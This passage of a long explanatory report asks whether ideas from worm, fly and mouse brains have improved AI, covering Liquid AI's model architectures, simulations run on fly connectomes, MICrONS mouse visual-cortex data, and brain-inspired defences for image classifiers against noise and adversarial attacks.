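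### How much of the worm is left in Liquid AI's models

Language modeling is a harder test for liquid networks because they must compete with transformers. Liquid AI calls its products Liquid Foundation Models. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company chose the architecture for the second generation, LFM2. An automated search assembled candidate models from building blocks that included CfC, Liquid-S4 (another descendant of the liquid network), several designs with no link to the worm, and the attention layers used in transformers. Engineers trained candidates, scored them on more than 50 internal tests, and measured their speed and memory use on a phone and a laptop.

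The search repeatedly returned a simple combination without liquid blocks. Most layers are "gated short convolutions" (10 of 16 in the 1.2-billion-parameter model), and the rest are attention layers.

A gated short convolution works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it takes a list of numbers h and calculates three new lists from it, B, C and h̃. It then computes:

y = B ⊙ h̃
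z = Conv(y)
output = Linear(C ⊙ z)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Conv uses fixed weights to blend each token's numbers with those of the two tokens before it. Linear is an ordinary layer of weighted sums.

This block resembles the liquid equation only in that B and C depend on the input and control how much of the signal passes through, much as f does in a liquid neuron. It has no differential equation, time constant or target value A, and no feedback loop carries its activity forward. Gates like these are common in networks with no connection to worms. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* describes LFM2 as "liquid-inspired", which is fair as company history but misleading about how the model works.

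Liquid AI's founders invented liquid networks, so the company had good reason to keep them if they worked. The search is therefore fairly strong evidence that they did not help in small language models on phones and laptops. They may still be useful elsewhere. A time constant makes obvious sense for a camera or a heart monitor, where the signal changes continuously, but less for a sentence, which is a sequence of separate tokens. Researchers are still developing the idea. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026), for example, builds a liquid gate into the attention mechanism.

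Liquid AI's newest model family has moved further towards standard designs. *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a model with 24 layers, of which 13 are gated short convolutions, 6 are ordinary attention and 5 are attention limited to the nearest 256 tokens. Engineers tried replacing some convolutions with other kinds of block, and the limited attention gave the best balance of quality and speed.

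### Comparison with ordinary models

Liquid AI measured LFM2's speed on a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone, alongside models of similar size from other developers. The figures below are in tokens per second:

| Model | Reading a 1,000-token prompt | Writing after it | Reading a 4,000-token prompt | Writing after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 335 | 69.8 | 222 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 229 | 54.6 | 130 | 37.8 |
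| Gemma-3-1B | 377 | 67.5 | 295 | 67.1 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 143 | 33.8 | 116 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79 | 24.2 | 51 | 15.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98 | 26.1 | 66 | 19.2 |

LFM2 is clearly faster than most of these models. The exception is Google's Gemma-3-1B, which processes both prompts faster than LFM2-1.2B and generates text faster after the long one. Gemma relies mostly on attention limited to nearby text, a technique Liquid AI later adopted for LFM3.

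The company also reports good results for quality. *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (Liquid AI, 2026) compares a model that uses 2 billion of its 24 billion parameters for each token with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese model about 50 percent larger. Liquid AI considers its model competitive on five of eight tests of tool use and agent tasks. On one of them, AutomationBench, it scored 27.69 against Qwen's 8.72. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the companies also used different training data and methods. Even if the architecture explains the results, very little of its design comes from the worm.

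### Did the worm make AI more capable?

The worm-derived equation probably brought a modest improvement for small controllers and some kinds of sensor data. The strongest results are smoother steering and better traffic prediction, but an ordinary continuous-time network with sparse wiring avoided crashes about as well. In language models, simpler blocks performed better than the equation. Work inspired by the worm led to a company with efficient products, but the company dropped most of what it had taken from the worm before releasing LFM2.

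The case gives some support to the 2011 workshop's argument that partial models of brains would produce useful ideas for AI before anyone finished an emulation. The synapse formula came partly from a simulation of one worm circuit, and Hasani and Radu Grosu, another inventor, also worked on c302, OpenWorm's software for modelling the worm's nervous system. Knowledge passed from attempts to simulate a nervous system into AI without a working emulation. The benefit to AI was much smaller than the workshop feared, but a worm is a very limited source of ideas about intelligence.

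The term "human-like" barely applies to these systems. The driving network steered somewhat like a person because it learned from recordings of human drivers, as the rival networks did from the same recordings. Liquid AI's language models write like people because they learned from human text. Nothing in the worm's synapses gives either system human motives or a human way of representing the world.

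## The fruit fly: running a measured wiring diagram as a network

The 19-neuron driving network was based on the worm's general layout but used none of its individual connections. With the fruit fly, researchers can load the measured wiring into a computer, add rules for how the neurons behave, and run it. They can then scramble the wiring to see how much the original wiring mattered.

### The female and male maps

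Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues presented a wiring map of one adult female fly's whole brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that the updated map has 139,255 neurons and 2,701,601 connections, excluding the weakest connections. The map lacks the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it shows only part of the path that signals take to the legs and wings.

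The male map fills that gap. It includes the nerve cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in *Cell* on 3 September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from a Cambridge laboratory that worked on the map, reports 11,710 cell types among the 166,700 neurons.

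Each map shows one fly, and wiring differs between flies. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the female map with an earlier partial map of another fly. Most strong connections appeared in both, but the number of synapses in a connection varied surprisingly widely, even within one animal. The most common cell type in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. As a rule of thumb, a connection is highly consistent between flies if it has more than 10 synapses or supplies more than 1 percent of the receiving neuron's input.

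The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes the female map as a table with about 139,000 rows and columns, in which each number gives the strength of the connection between two neurons and most are zero. To simulate a brain from either map, a modeller has to add information or assumptions about how the neurons behave. One option is to assume that they all work alike. Another is to find the missing values by training.

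### Using synapse counts as connection strengths

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made the female map run without any training. They gave 127,400 neurons the same leaky integrate-and-fire rules:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the signal it is receiving. The signal fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage leaks away with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. Its spike then changes g in each neuron it feeds by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. The spike raises g if the neuron's chemical transmitter excites other cells and lowers g if it inhibits them.

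Suppose two neurons share 10 synapses. A spike adds 2.75 millivolts to g, but g fades so quickly that v rises by only about 0.4 millivolts. A neuron at rest needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which would take a single spike through about 160 synapses or several smaller signals arriving close together. The researchers were free to choose only one value, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and took the others from earlier measurements and models of flies.

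The researchers mainly tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. They made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, and MN9 became active in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 became active in only 1 run out of 100. The wiring matters for this prediction, though few random networks would happen to activate one particular neuron out of 127,400 in response to sugar.

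### What the 91 percent counts

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of their model's 164 tested predictions agreed with experiments. Most were yes-or-no predictions about a type of neuron, such as whether activating it would make the fly extend its proboscis. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a fly's brain activity or behaviour the model reproduces. The researchers did not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

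Well over half of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types. The team bred flies in which light could switch on one type at a time, and watched the proboscis. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10 of them. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was right about 91. Its accuracy was therefore 95 percent, but always guessing "no movement" would have scored 87 percent, because 92 of the 106 types produced no movement. The model found 10 of the 14 types that did move the proboscis. Agreement on the predictions outside the screen was 84 percent.

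This is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and some of the correct predictions were surprising. One group of taste neurons was thought to attract flies to weak salt, but activating those neurons in the model suppressed feeding. Activating them in living flies also suppressed feeding.

The model did worst with inhibition and slow chemical signals. Its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. In a living fly, the same inhibition might silence an active cell that was inhibiting others. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, and its predictions were wrong for Usnea, a cell type that appears to rely on them.

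Some experiments took very little effort to run on the model. The researchers silenced 200 neurons one at a time, at eight levels of sugar stimulation, to find out which ones feeding depends on. Experiments like these partly answer Gershman's doubts about learning principles from brain data, but the team learned how a fly's feeding circuit works, which is not yet a principle an AI engineer can use.

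### Filling the gaps by task training

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. Wiring data determined which neurons connect and with how many synapses, and data on transmitters and receptors determined whether each connection excites or inhibits. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues set the model's unknown values by task training, which adjusts them to improve performance on a task, instead of measuring them in the brain.

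That left three kinds of unknown: how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit across the visual field, so the team used the same values in all 721 columns of the model, much as a convolutional network shares weights. They had to find 734 numbers, whereas without the wiring data they would have needed well over a million.

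The task was to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in a scene, using clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A small second network produced this estimate from the activity of the simulated fly neurons. It received only one instant of activity at a time, so the fly network had to detect the motion. The team trained both networks together using backpropagation through time. They made 50 models this way and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of real fly neurons.

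The models were trained without any recordings of neurons. Experimenters had established whether 32 cell types prefer light getting brighter or darker, and the models' median prediction was still correct for all 32. The best single model was correct for 30. The models also predicted that T4 and T5 cells, the fly's known motion detectors, are sensitive to the direction of movement.

They reproduced much of the mechanism too. A T4 cell receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and delayed inhibition from one side. A bright edge arriving from the other side triggers the excitation first, so the cell responds. An edge arriving from the inhibitory side triggers the inhibition first, but the delay makes it coincide with the excitation and largely cancel it.

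The team removed parts of the model in turn to see which mattered. Models with the real wiring but random values still predicted the preference for brighter or darker light well, but predicted direction poorly. The 32 correct answers are therefore due more to the wiring than to the training. Trained models also predicted neural activity poorly when they were given only the connections between cell types, and not those between individual neurons.

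Task training did not always find the right mechanism. Real T4c cells respond to upward movement. The simulated cells did the same in some of the 50 models (average task error 5.297), preferred downward movement in others (5.316), and had no preference in a third group (5.357). Models with the direction backwards were therefore only about 0.4 percent worse at the task, and the researchers could identify the correct group with confidence because other scientists had already recorded from T4c cells. In a brain region that nobody has recorded from, choosing a model by such a small difference in error would be risky, which is one reason some people think that filling gaps by training makes emulations less faithful.

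The method should work better where each neuron connects to few others, because fewer connection strengths are unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network as a brain with known wiring and unknown connection strengths, then trained a copy on the same task. The median correlation between activity in the copies and the originals was 0.85 when the networks had 10 percent of all possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80 percent. Adding even rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density, so emulation would benefit greatly if microscopists could reliably estimate a synapse's strength from its appearance.

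### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup whose team includes Philip Shiu, connected both models to a simulated body. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross credited several behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" in his announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. He also said the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy, a figure that probably comes from the screen of 106 cell types.

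The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, walks on and eats. The work behind this is divided as follows:

| Part of the performance | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| Which sensory neurons respond to food or dust, and how strongly | Links that Eon set by hand |
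| How activity spreads through the brain | Shiu and colleagues' spiking model |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| When to turn, walk, groom or eat | A few output neurons in the spiking model |
| How far a given firing rate turns the fly | Links that Eon set by hand |
| How the legs move in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
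| Weight, contact and friction | MuJoCo, a standard physics program |

The brain model selects among a handful of behaviours and steers, while ordinary software works out how to carry them out. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. But a real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord and work in groups. Eon's interface uses only a few of them.

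The virtual fly can't form memories, because nothing that happens to it changes its synapses. Even after finding food in the same corner a hundred times, it would be no better at finding it there again. Eon says that plasticity and learning are largely missing, as are hormones and internal states such as hunger. Unlike a living fly, the virtual fly would react to sugar the same way just after eating as it did before.

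A programmer could produce the same sequence with a few rules: turn towards the stronger taste, groom when dusty, and eat on reaching food. Eon's version is interesting because some of those rules emerge from measured wiring. This is useful for testing brain models, but it gives an AI developer no new ability. Eon calls the fly a research and demonstration platform, and warns against treating it as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

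### Doom, Minecraft and day trading

Hobbyists began connecting the male map to games within days of its publication in Cell. Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) reports that on 5 September the Georgia Tech graduate student Evan Sinclair Smith showed a fly in Minecraft that could fly, groom itself and look for food. Others used the map to play Doom and Super Mario 64. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer turns simulated fly brain into a crypto day trader* describes a version that reads price charts.

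The map is free to download and compact. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a second Minecraft version that stores 6.3 million connections in a file of about 23 megabytes. Its developers dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses and gave the neurons rules much like those of Shiu and colleagues.

In all these projects, somebody had to choose which neurons an event in the game stimulates and which neurons control which button. The Doom developer Alex Wormuth, quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), says that each frame stimulates sensory neurons and that neural activity is mapped to the controls. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that such choices can dominate the finished system's behaviour.

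If a developer connects Doom's trigger to neurons that become active whenever the picture brightens, the character will shoot when a door opens onto a lit room or when an enemy fires. A light meter connected to the trigger would do the same, even though the shooting may look purposeful. To find out what the fly's wiring contributes, the developer can keep the input and output layers, scramble the connections between them, and compare the scores. A trading program needs the same test, because someone who buys and sells at random can also make money for a while.

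What the games show of actual skill is not impressive. In the Super Mario 64 video, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

Wormuth's version also stimulates two dopamine cells as a reinforcement signal when the player takes damage. In a living fly, dopamine helps change synapses in the mushroom body. The wiring map contains no rule for that change, so the model can learn from the signal only if the developer adds one.

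Some demonstrations use the wiring less than they appear to. *A real fly brain*, which runs in a web browser, explains on its page that a network trained by reinforcement learning controls the fly's walking and that the connectome plays no part in it. A separate stabiliser keeps the fly from toppling over.

### Does fly wiring make a better AI component?

In Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, Carlos Ribeiro, whose Lisbon team contributed to the map, suggests that the fly's architecture could offer principles for designing more efficient artificial systems. Several groups have tried using the wiring as the starting point for an AI network.

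A common control is degree-preserving rewiring. A program picks two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A now connects to D and C to B. After enough swaps, each neuron has the same number of inputs and outputs as before but almost entirely different partners.

The strongest positive result comes from Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They built a network from all 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections in the male map, including connections with a single synapse. They ignored the synapse counts and trained the strength of every connection from a random start. The units follow this rule:

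h(t + 1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α tanh(u(t) + W h(t))

Here h is the units' activity, u is the input, and W holds the connection strengths, which are zero wherever the fly has no connection. With α at 0.5, each unit keeps half of its previous activity at every step. The input and output layers aren't trained, and the rewired networks use the same layers, so this experiment avoids the main problem with the games.

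One task was to add two numbers with a sum of at most 100. The networks trained on 3,584 sums and were tested on 792 new ones. The other was to describe sensations on a fly's legs in English, using a vocabulary of 100 words. The researchers fed touch, taste, movement and pressure signals to 2,837 neurons that carry such signals in a real fly. The network might then have to report, for example, that strong pressure on one leg came before weak movement on another.

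The researchers scored the descriptions using a scene, the same events in reverse order, and the correct description of each. The network passed only if it gave each correct pairing a higher probability than either incorrect one. Random scores would pass one time in six. In a further test, they changed one detail of a scene, such as the strength of a sensation, and checked whether the network changed its preferred description to match.

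| Test | Fly wiring | Rewired controls | Dense network with as many connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sums | 92.8% | 67.9% | – |
| Order of sensations, averaged over four placements of the word inputs and outputs | 61.6% | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Order of sensations, standard placement, 20 controls | 71.4% | 46.6% | – |
| Change of one detail | 34.1% | 8.7% | 3.4% |

The language result is more convincing than the addition result. The best of the 20 rewired networks scored 58.9 percent on the language task, below the score with fly wiring. The addition test used only three rewired networks, and its four runs with fly wiring varied widely, with the worst scoring 78.8 percent.

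The fly's particular wiring explains only part of the fly network's lead over the dense network. In a dense network every unit connects to every other, so 25.6 million connections are enough for only 5,058 units. The fly network has 33 times as many units, which gives it much more room to store recent inputs. The rewired networks have as many units as the fly network, and they also beat the dense one easily. In the test on the order of sensations, about two thirds of the lead remains after rewiring, so that part must come from something other than the fly's particular wiring, such as having more units or fewer connections per unit.

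The fly network is not yet a practical component. To add two numbers, it runs 64 steps through 25.6 million connections, or about 1.6 billion multiplications, and still gets about 7 percent of the answers wrong. A fairer test of its usefulness to engineers would compare it with a well-tuned modern network, such as a small transformer, using the same amount of computation.

### Null and mixed results

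*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how a poor control can create an apparent advantage for the real wiring. The study used Lappalainen and colleagues' visual network to judge the direction of a moving edge. In the first comparison, the real and random networks both started with values already trained for the real wiring. After five training steps, the real wiring had an error of 0.514 and the random wiring 0.698. When both started from scratch, the gap disappeared. Against degree-preserving controls, the errors were 0.5155 for the fly and 0.5172 for the controls.

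This is a good warning about unfair starting points, but it is weak evidence that the wiring makes no difference. The networks trained for only 5 or 10 steps. They gave a direction as two numbers, its cosine and sine. If the error is an average over the two, a network that always answered zero would have an error of 0.5, and neither network had learned anything useful by that standard. Dhiman also made only 250,000 swaps, which can move at most 500,000 of the 1.5 million connections. At least two thirds of each control's wiring therefore still came from the fly, compared with less than 1 percent in Cho and colleagues' controls.

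*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports a more revealing null result. The fly's compass circuit tracks which way the animal is facing. In a pilot experiment, the researchers trained networks with the circuit's real wiring, with a partial shuffle, and with 70 percent of the connections moved. Over 40 steps, the networks with 70 percent moved held a heading as well as those with the real wiring, and better than the partly shuffled ones.

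But in the four networks with real wiring that learned the task, activity formed a ring in which each position stands for a heading, while none of the 12 shuffled networks passed the researchers' test for a ring. Two more networks with real wiring failed to learn the task, and the researchers excluded them. The real wiring gave the network a particular internal organisation without making it better at the task over this period. That organisation matters to a neuroscientist trying to explain the fly's compass, but an engineer who only needs a heading has no reason to prefer the fly's wiring.

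Trained networks can be fragile. In the same pilot, changing every weight by 1 percent, in the most harmful combination, raised the typical error from 3 degrees to 21. Shuffled networks were as sensitive as real ones. An engineer who trains a network on one version of a connectome therefore can't assume it will still work after small corrections to the map.

Wiring also affected the internal activity of the fly-body controller in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. With the real connectome, sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct activity patterns that changed with the fly's movements. In a random network with the same numbers of neurons and connections, the patterns were nearly uniform. However, the random network did not preserve each neuron's number of connections, and distinct activity patterns do not by themselves show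 that a controller moves the body better.

Other results are mixed. According to Cho and colleagues, a 2026 study by McAllister and colleagues used small pieces of the fly's wiring as reservoirs, which are networks with fixed connections where only the output layer learns. These generally performed about as well as random reservoirs, though the fly's wiring did better relative to the total strength of its connections and was more robust to the loss of neurons. A 2021 comparison also found that random structures did about as well as biological ones. Popular AI mentions another study that found no consistent advantage for fly wiring in hashing, which turns data into short codes that a computer can search quickly.

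### What in the wiring might help

If Cho and colleagues' result holds up, engineers will want to know which feature of the wiring produced it. Some features may only save space in a small head. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, scrambling the connections without regard to distance substantially increased the total length of wire, which would burden a fly but not software.

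The loss of two-way connections is a more plausible explanation for the lower scores. In the male map, about 30 percent of connections are matched by one running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5 percent after rewiring. These pairs form short loops, which could help a network retain a signal while it computes an answer. Rewiring also shortens the average route from the leg senses to the output units from 2.55 connections to 1.38. This leaves fewer stages for processing a sensation, which might also explain the lower scores.

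Cho and colleagues suggest testing controls that preserve these features. If a random network with 30 percent two-way connections performed as well as the fly's, an engineer could generate one with a short program and would not need a connectome, although the idea of trying it would still have come from the map. If it performed worse, something more specific to the fly's wiring would explain the difference, and the case for using measured brains as AI architectures would be much stronger.

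## The mouse visual cortex and image models trained on neural recordings

Neuroscientists made the fly maps to understand flies, and AI researchers tried out the wiring afterwards. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a mouse brain map in order to improve AI, through a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS). The programme's record is a direct test of whether mapping a brain improves AI. Over the same period, several groups trained image-recognition networks to resemble the visual cortex of mice and monkeys.

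### What IARPA hoped to get

Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported that IARPA had committed $100 million and recruited three teams. One team, at Carnegie Mellon University, expected to spend $12 million over five years, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Joins IARPA Project To Reverse-Engineer Brain Algorithms* (2016).

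Jacob Vogelstein, the programme's manager, explained the reasoning behind it to potential applicants in *New funding opportunity*. Neuroscientists knew a fair amount about single neurons and about whole regions of the brain, but much less about circuits of hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons. Vogelstein thought machine learning was brittle partly because it didn't do whatever these circuits do. Many theories hold that the cortex repeats the same basic operations at each stage of processing. If so, researchers could learn those operations by studying a small, well-chosen piece of it.

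The ultimate goals included one-shot learning, which means recognising a new kind of object after seeing a single example. The algorithms were also meant to eventually sort unlabelled data into groups and divide a scene into its parts with "human-like proficiency". The plan had three phases, each ending with a machine-learning test. The tests covered judging similarity, then classifying new examples, then recognising objects despite changes in their appearance. Teams would base their first algorithms on published neuroscience and improve them as their own experiments produced results.

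### Recording and mapping the same tissue

The main dataset comes from one mouse, which watched natural and artificial videos while researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then imaged roughly a cubic millimetre of the same tissue with an electron microscope. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, one of the MICrONS papers published in 2025.

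The part of this dataset that combines reliable wiring with recorded activity is much smaller. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used 13,952 neurons that people had matched by hand between the recordings and the electron microscope images. Tracing a neuron's outgoing fibre, or axon, to its many distant ends still takes a lot of manual correction, so the study covers the outputs of only 148 neurons. These connect to 4,811 others whose responses are also known.

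### Similar neurons connect

Ding and colleagues tested whether neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. Similar neurons might connect more often only because they grow near each other, so for each of the 148 neurons, the researchers compared the cells it connects to with near misses, cells that had a branch within 5 micrometres of its axon but no synapse with it. The neurons' responses were most similar to those of the connected cells, less similar to those of the near misses, and least similar to those of other cells in the same region. This "like-to-like" rule held within the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images, within higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them.

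A neuron responds to particular features, such as a certain texture, in a particular part of the visual field. After the researchers accounted for how close two neurons' branches were, a synapse between them was still more likely if they responded to similar features, but not if they responded to nearby parts of the visual field. Cells receiving input from the same neuron also resembled each other more than this tendency alone would predict.

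The rule is a statistical tendency that leaves most of the wiring unexplained. For example, the correlation between how similarly two connected neurons respond and the size of their synapse was 0.032, which accounts for about 0.1 percent of the variation in synapse size. A modeller who knew only what each neuron responds to could not use this rule to work out the wiring.

In the experiment most relevant to AI, Ding and colleagues trained an ordinary recurrent network with 1,000 units on a simple image classification task, using no mouse data. Training produced both patterns, at about the same strength as in the mouse. Removing like-to-like connections reduced the network's accuracy more than removing random connections of equal strength. This suggests that the like-to-like rule is useful for recognising images and that standard training produces it automatically, so an AI engineer would gain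 little from adding it by hand.

### A digital twin of mouse vision

To compare responses to many more videos than a mouse could watch, Ding and colleagues relied on a digital twin, which Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. It is a network with four parts:

1. One part uses the position of the mouse's eye to calculate what the screen looked like from there.
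2. Another turns running speed and pupil size into an estimate of how alert the mouse was.
3. The core, which is by far the largest part, converts the video and this estimate into a set of visual features at every position. It combines convolutional layers with an LSTM.
4. The readout gives each neuron one position in the image and 512 weights. It multiplies the features at that position by the weights and adds them up to predict the neuron's activity.

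Every mouse's twin uses the same core. Wang and colleagues trained it on over 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering around 66,000 neurons. For a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts. This works because different mice process images in similar ways, so the twin has to learn only what is specific to the new mouse.

The researchers scored accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the neurons. On new natural videos, twins with the shared core passed a median score of 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of training data from the new mouse, while models trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour. The twins could also predict responses to kinds of image absent from their training, including still photographs, flashing dots and moving noise. After training on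 16 minutes of natural video, they scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patches. For the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest preference for lines at one angle, the twin's estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

The twin learned only from recordings, without any wiring data, but its 512 weights for each neuron still contain some anatomical information. A simple classifier could use these weights to identify which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance.

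The twin is very useful for neuroscience because researchers can still show it new images now that the MICrONS mouse is dead. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used it in this way. This work mostly transfers methods from AI to neuroscience, since the twin's core uses standard AI components and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to more data.

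### Training a network to see similarities as a mouse does

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used MICrONS funding and mouse recordings to help train an image classifier. They hoped this would make it more robust to random noise, which often causes image networks to fail, and to adversarial attacks. In an adversarial attack, someone calculates which pixels to alter, and in which direction, to fool the network with changes too small for a person to notice.

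The researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. For every pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the two patterns of activity were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a standard network to classify small pictures from CIFAR10 while also giving the mouse's photographs the same pattern of similarities. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

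L = L_task + α [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

L_task measures classification errors, the two S values are the similarity of a pair of photographs in the mouse and in the network, and α sets how much the mouse data count. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1. If two photographs have a similarity of 0.8 in the mouse and 0.2 in the network, the squared term is 0.80. If training raises the network's value to 0.7, the term falls to 0.05.

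With the heaviest noise, the network trained this way classified about 50 percent of images correctly, compared with about 20 percent for an ordinary one. It lost only a little accuracy on clean images, and training took about twice as long. For adversarial attacks, the researchers measured the smallest change to the pixels that fooled each network, as a fraction of the range from black to white:

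| Added to ordinary training | Median change needed to fool the network |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0025 |
| Similarities from another image network | 0.0028 |
| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.0030 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training, no brain data | 0.029 |

Shuffling the mouse data destroys the information about which photographs the mouse's cortex treated as alike, yet more than half of the gain remained. Adversarial training, the standard engineering method, was over eight times as strong. It trains the network to give the right answers for images altered to fool it. Li and colleagues point out that this method takes a lot of computation and protects poorly against kinds of change it wasn't trained on, whereas the mouse data helped against several kinds.

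Training on raw recordings did not give the same protection against noise. The mouse's responses varied so much between viewings of the same image that the researchers had to train a model, a forerunner of the digital twin, to predict them and use its cleaner predictions instead.

### The same effect without a mouse

A later study, *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024), suggests that the classifier didn't need the mouse data. The similarities between images that Li and colleagues had taken from V1 had a correlation of 0.83 with similarities computed from the images' pixels. Attias and colleagues replaced the mouse data with a rule that needs only the images. If the pixel similarity of two images is above a threshold, usually 0.8, the network should treat them as alike. If it is below −0.8, the network should treat them as opposites,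 and anything in between counts as unrelated.

The rule protected networks as well as the mouse data did against random noise and two kinds of attack, and both methods failed against a third kind. Attias and colleagues found that their rule made networks rely more on the broad features of an image and less on fine detail, where many adversarial changes occur. They tested only attackers who can't see inside the network, so the two methods might still differ against stronger attacks.

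Using pixel similarities without the threshold worked less well, so the new rule does more than copy the cortex. Attias and colleagues found the rule by asking what the mouse data had contributed. Engineers took a hint from the recordings, as they had from studies of cat vision when developing convolutional networks, and then found a version that needed fewer resources. The new method was still weaker than networks designed specifically to resist attacks.

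### A model of V1 in front of a network

Dapello, Marques and colleagues built the biology into the network's structure in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). Their co-author David Cox had led one of the three MICrONS teams. The researchers first surveyed 30 image networks and found that those better at predicting the activity of monkey V1 neurons were also harder to fool, with a correlation of 0.85.

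They then replaced the first stage of several networks with a fixed model of monkey V1. An image first passes through filters that respond to stripes of various angles and widths, in proportions chosen to match earlier measurements in monkeys. Half the filters feed model simple cells and half feed model complex cells. The model then adds random noise to each cell's output, with a variance equal to the output, because real neurons' responses vary by about that much. The rest of the network learns in the usual way.

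With the V1 stage, a standard network could withstand adversarial changes about four times as large at the same accuracy, and its accuracy on clean images stayed largely intact. The researchers compared it with two engineered defences, adversarial training and a method designed for noisy or blurred pictures. Each defence did best on the problem it was designed for but barely helped with the other, while the V1 network helped with both. Averaged over attacks and damaged images, its accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher than the next-best method's, or 5.3 points higher when clean images were included.

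This is the best result for a biological ingredient in image recognition. Much of the protection from attacks came from the noise. Noise can make a network look safe merely by disrupting the attacker's calculations, so the researchers averaged ten calculations at every step of an attack. Much of the protection also remained when they switched the noise off during the attack, so training with noise had led the later layers to rely on sturdier features. Noise alone did not explain the result, since it worked much better when combined with the V1 filters.

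The design used decades of recordings from single neurons but no connectome. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) extended it in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* by adding a model of the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex.

Engineered defences have also improved. In a listing by RobustBench, which ranks defences against standard attacks, the top network correctly classified 93.7 percent of clean images and 73.7 percent under attack. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.031, about nine times the size of change that typically fooled Li and colleagues' network. The top network's developers used 300 million extra synthetic images and no brain recordings.

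### Matching monkey neurons

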